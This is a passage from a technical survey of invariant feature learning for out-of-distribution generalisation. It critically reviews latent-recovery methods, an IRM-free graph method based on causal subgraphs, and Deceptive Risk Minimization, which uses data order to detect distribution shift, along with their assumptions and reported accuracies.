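The invariant feature can still be recovered from the input, since $z_{inv} = x_1 - x_2^2$. But every linear score that uses $x_1$ also depends on $z_{spu}^2$, and one that uses only $x_2$ depends only on the spurious feature. So no linear representation isolates the invariant feature, however many environments there are. A non-linear network could compute $x_1 - x_2^2$, but the bottleneck would then no longer distinguish that network from one that also uses the spurious feature.

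One approach is to recover the latent features first and then remove the spurious ones. Deng and Jia describe two lines of work that do this with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into latent variables and reconstruct it from them. The first assumes that, given side information such as the environment or label, the latent variables follow a distribution from a particular family. The second separates the latent variables into two groups during compression and assumes that the groups are independent.

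Deng and Jia consider these assumptions strong. Even if the first stage succeeds, a second stage that relies only on invariance can still keep a redundant spurious feature. They suggest applying CSIB to the recovered features instead, provided these are a linear transformation of the true ones. Their proof would also require the transformation to be orthogonal, which not every linear transformation is. They describe the non-linear problem as unsolved.

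### Assuming that invariant features change less

The IRM constraint restricts how the label depends on the features but allows any change in the distribution of the features themselves. Some later methods use changes in this distribution as evidence. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) do this for graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*. They assume that the part of the graph the label depends on, such as a group of atoms responsible for a chemical property, varies less between environments than the rest of the graph.

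That assumption would solve the two-valued example, where $Z_{inv}$ has the same distribution in both training environments while $Z_{spu}$ is $-1$ or 1 in one and $-0.5$ or 0.5 in the other. It would not solve the constant-background example, because the two environments share no values of either feature. A learner relying on it could also select the wrong feature if two camera sites had similar vegetation but very different animals.

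Qiu and colleagues distinguish between fully and partially informative features but claim that their theory covers both. According to one of their lemmas, adding non-causal parts to the causal subgraph generally violates invariance. The lemma fails in the fully informative case, where the extra parts add no information about the label. The theorem therefore depends mostly on the assumption about smaller changes, which is close to the theorem's conclusion.

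Their method needs no environment labels because it does not measure these changes directly. One network scores the edges of a graph and keeps a fixed share of them, typically half. Another predicts the label from the selected subgraph. An additional term rewards the first network when the subgraph's representation has a large norm. Qiu and colleagues added this term because they found that the norm of a graph's representation and the accuracy of the prediction both fell as they randomly rewired more of the graph's edges.

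The method had the best score in all but two of the comparisons in the main results. On a graph version of the coloured digits, accuracy was 27.8% for ERM, 29.0% for IRM and 55.3% for the new method. On a synthetic test where the label is the shape attached to a larger base graph, and new base graphs appear at test time, accuracy was 63.8% for ERM, 59.9% for IRM and 82.5% for the new method.

In ablations on the coloured digits, selecting a subgraph without the norm term gave 49.6%, and adding the norm term to ERM without selection gave 27.3%. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from selecting a subgraph. The norm term added less than six points, which is weak support for the idea that it identifies the causal part.

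### Using the order of the data

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) replaces environment labels with the order in which the data were collected. The method looks for a representation in which the training sequence shows no change over time. This is useful when conditions change gradually, as outdoor light does over a day, because there may be no natural boundary between environments.

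The training penalty comes from a statistical test for changes in the data's distribution. For each new example, the test measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the earlier examples and ranks this distance against the others. If the data all come from one distribution, every rank is equally likely. The test calculates the winnings from imaginary bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and these winnings grow when the distribution shifts. If there is no shift, the probability that the winnings ever exceed 20 times the initial stake is at most 5%. Majumdar made the calculation differentiable, so that gradient descent can search for features that keep the winnings low. The test can run on all the examples together or on each label separately.

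This penalty can exclude redundant features that IRM permits. In the binary example, the distribution of a representation with both $X_{inv}$ and $X_{spu}$ changes over time if their rate of agreement changes, while that of a representation with only $X_{inv}$ stays the same provided the distribution of $X_{inv}$ does. But a network that combines both features and rounds the result would also hide the change.

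Majumdar tested the method on three problems. In the simplest, one input determines the label apart from 25% noise, and a second input agrees with the noisy label at a rate that falls smoothly from 100% to 70% during training and is 10% at test. ERM failed, while the new method came close to the maximum accuracy of 75%. On coloured digits with noisy labels, the colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in the first half of the data and 40% in the second. The method did about as well as IRM, although only IRM was given the point where the change occurred.

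In both of these problems, the spurious feature contains information about the label noise, so the invariant features are only partially informative. Results on them show that the order of the data can replace environment labels where IRM already works, but not that using the order solves the problem of fully informative features.

The third problem is closer to that case. A simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations to pick up a block and place it in a bowl. The table and bowl had three colour combinations in training and a new one at test. The bowl's position determines where the block belongs, so colour should add no further information. ERM's performance dropped sharply with the new colours, while the new method remained reliable. This is a single simulated task, and its output is a location rather than a class.

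The training colours varied only in their blue and green components. Majumdar points out that a representation could ignore those components, show no change throughout training, and still fail when the amount of red changes. A stronger test for shifts would not prevent this, because the training data contain no variation in red to detect. Other failures arise when the test misses a change, or when the invariant features change in frequency. Then every useful representation may appear to change over time, even though the relation between the invariant features and the label is stable.
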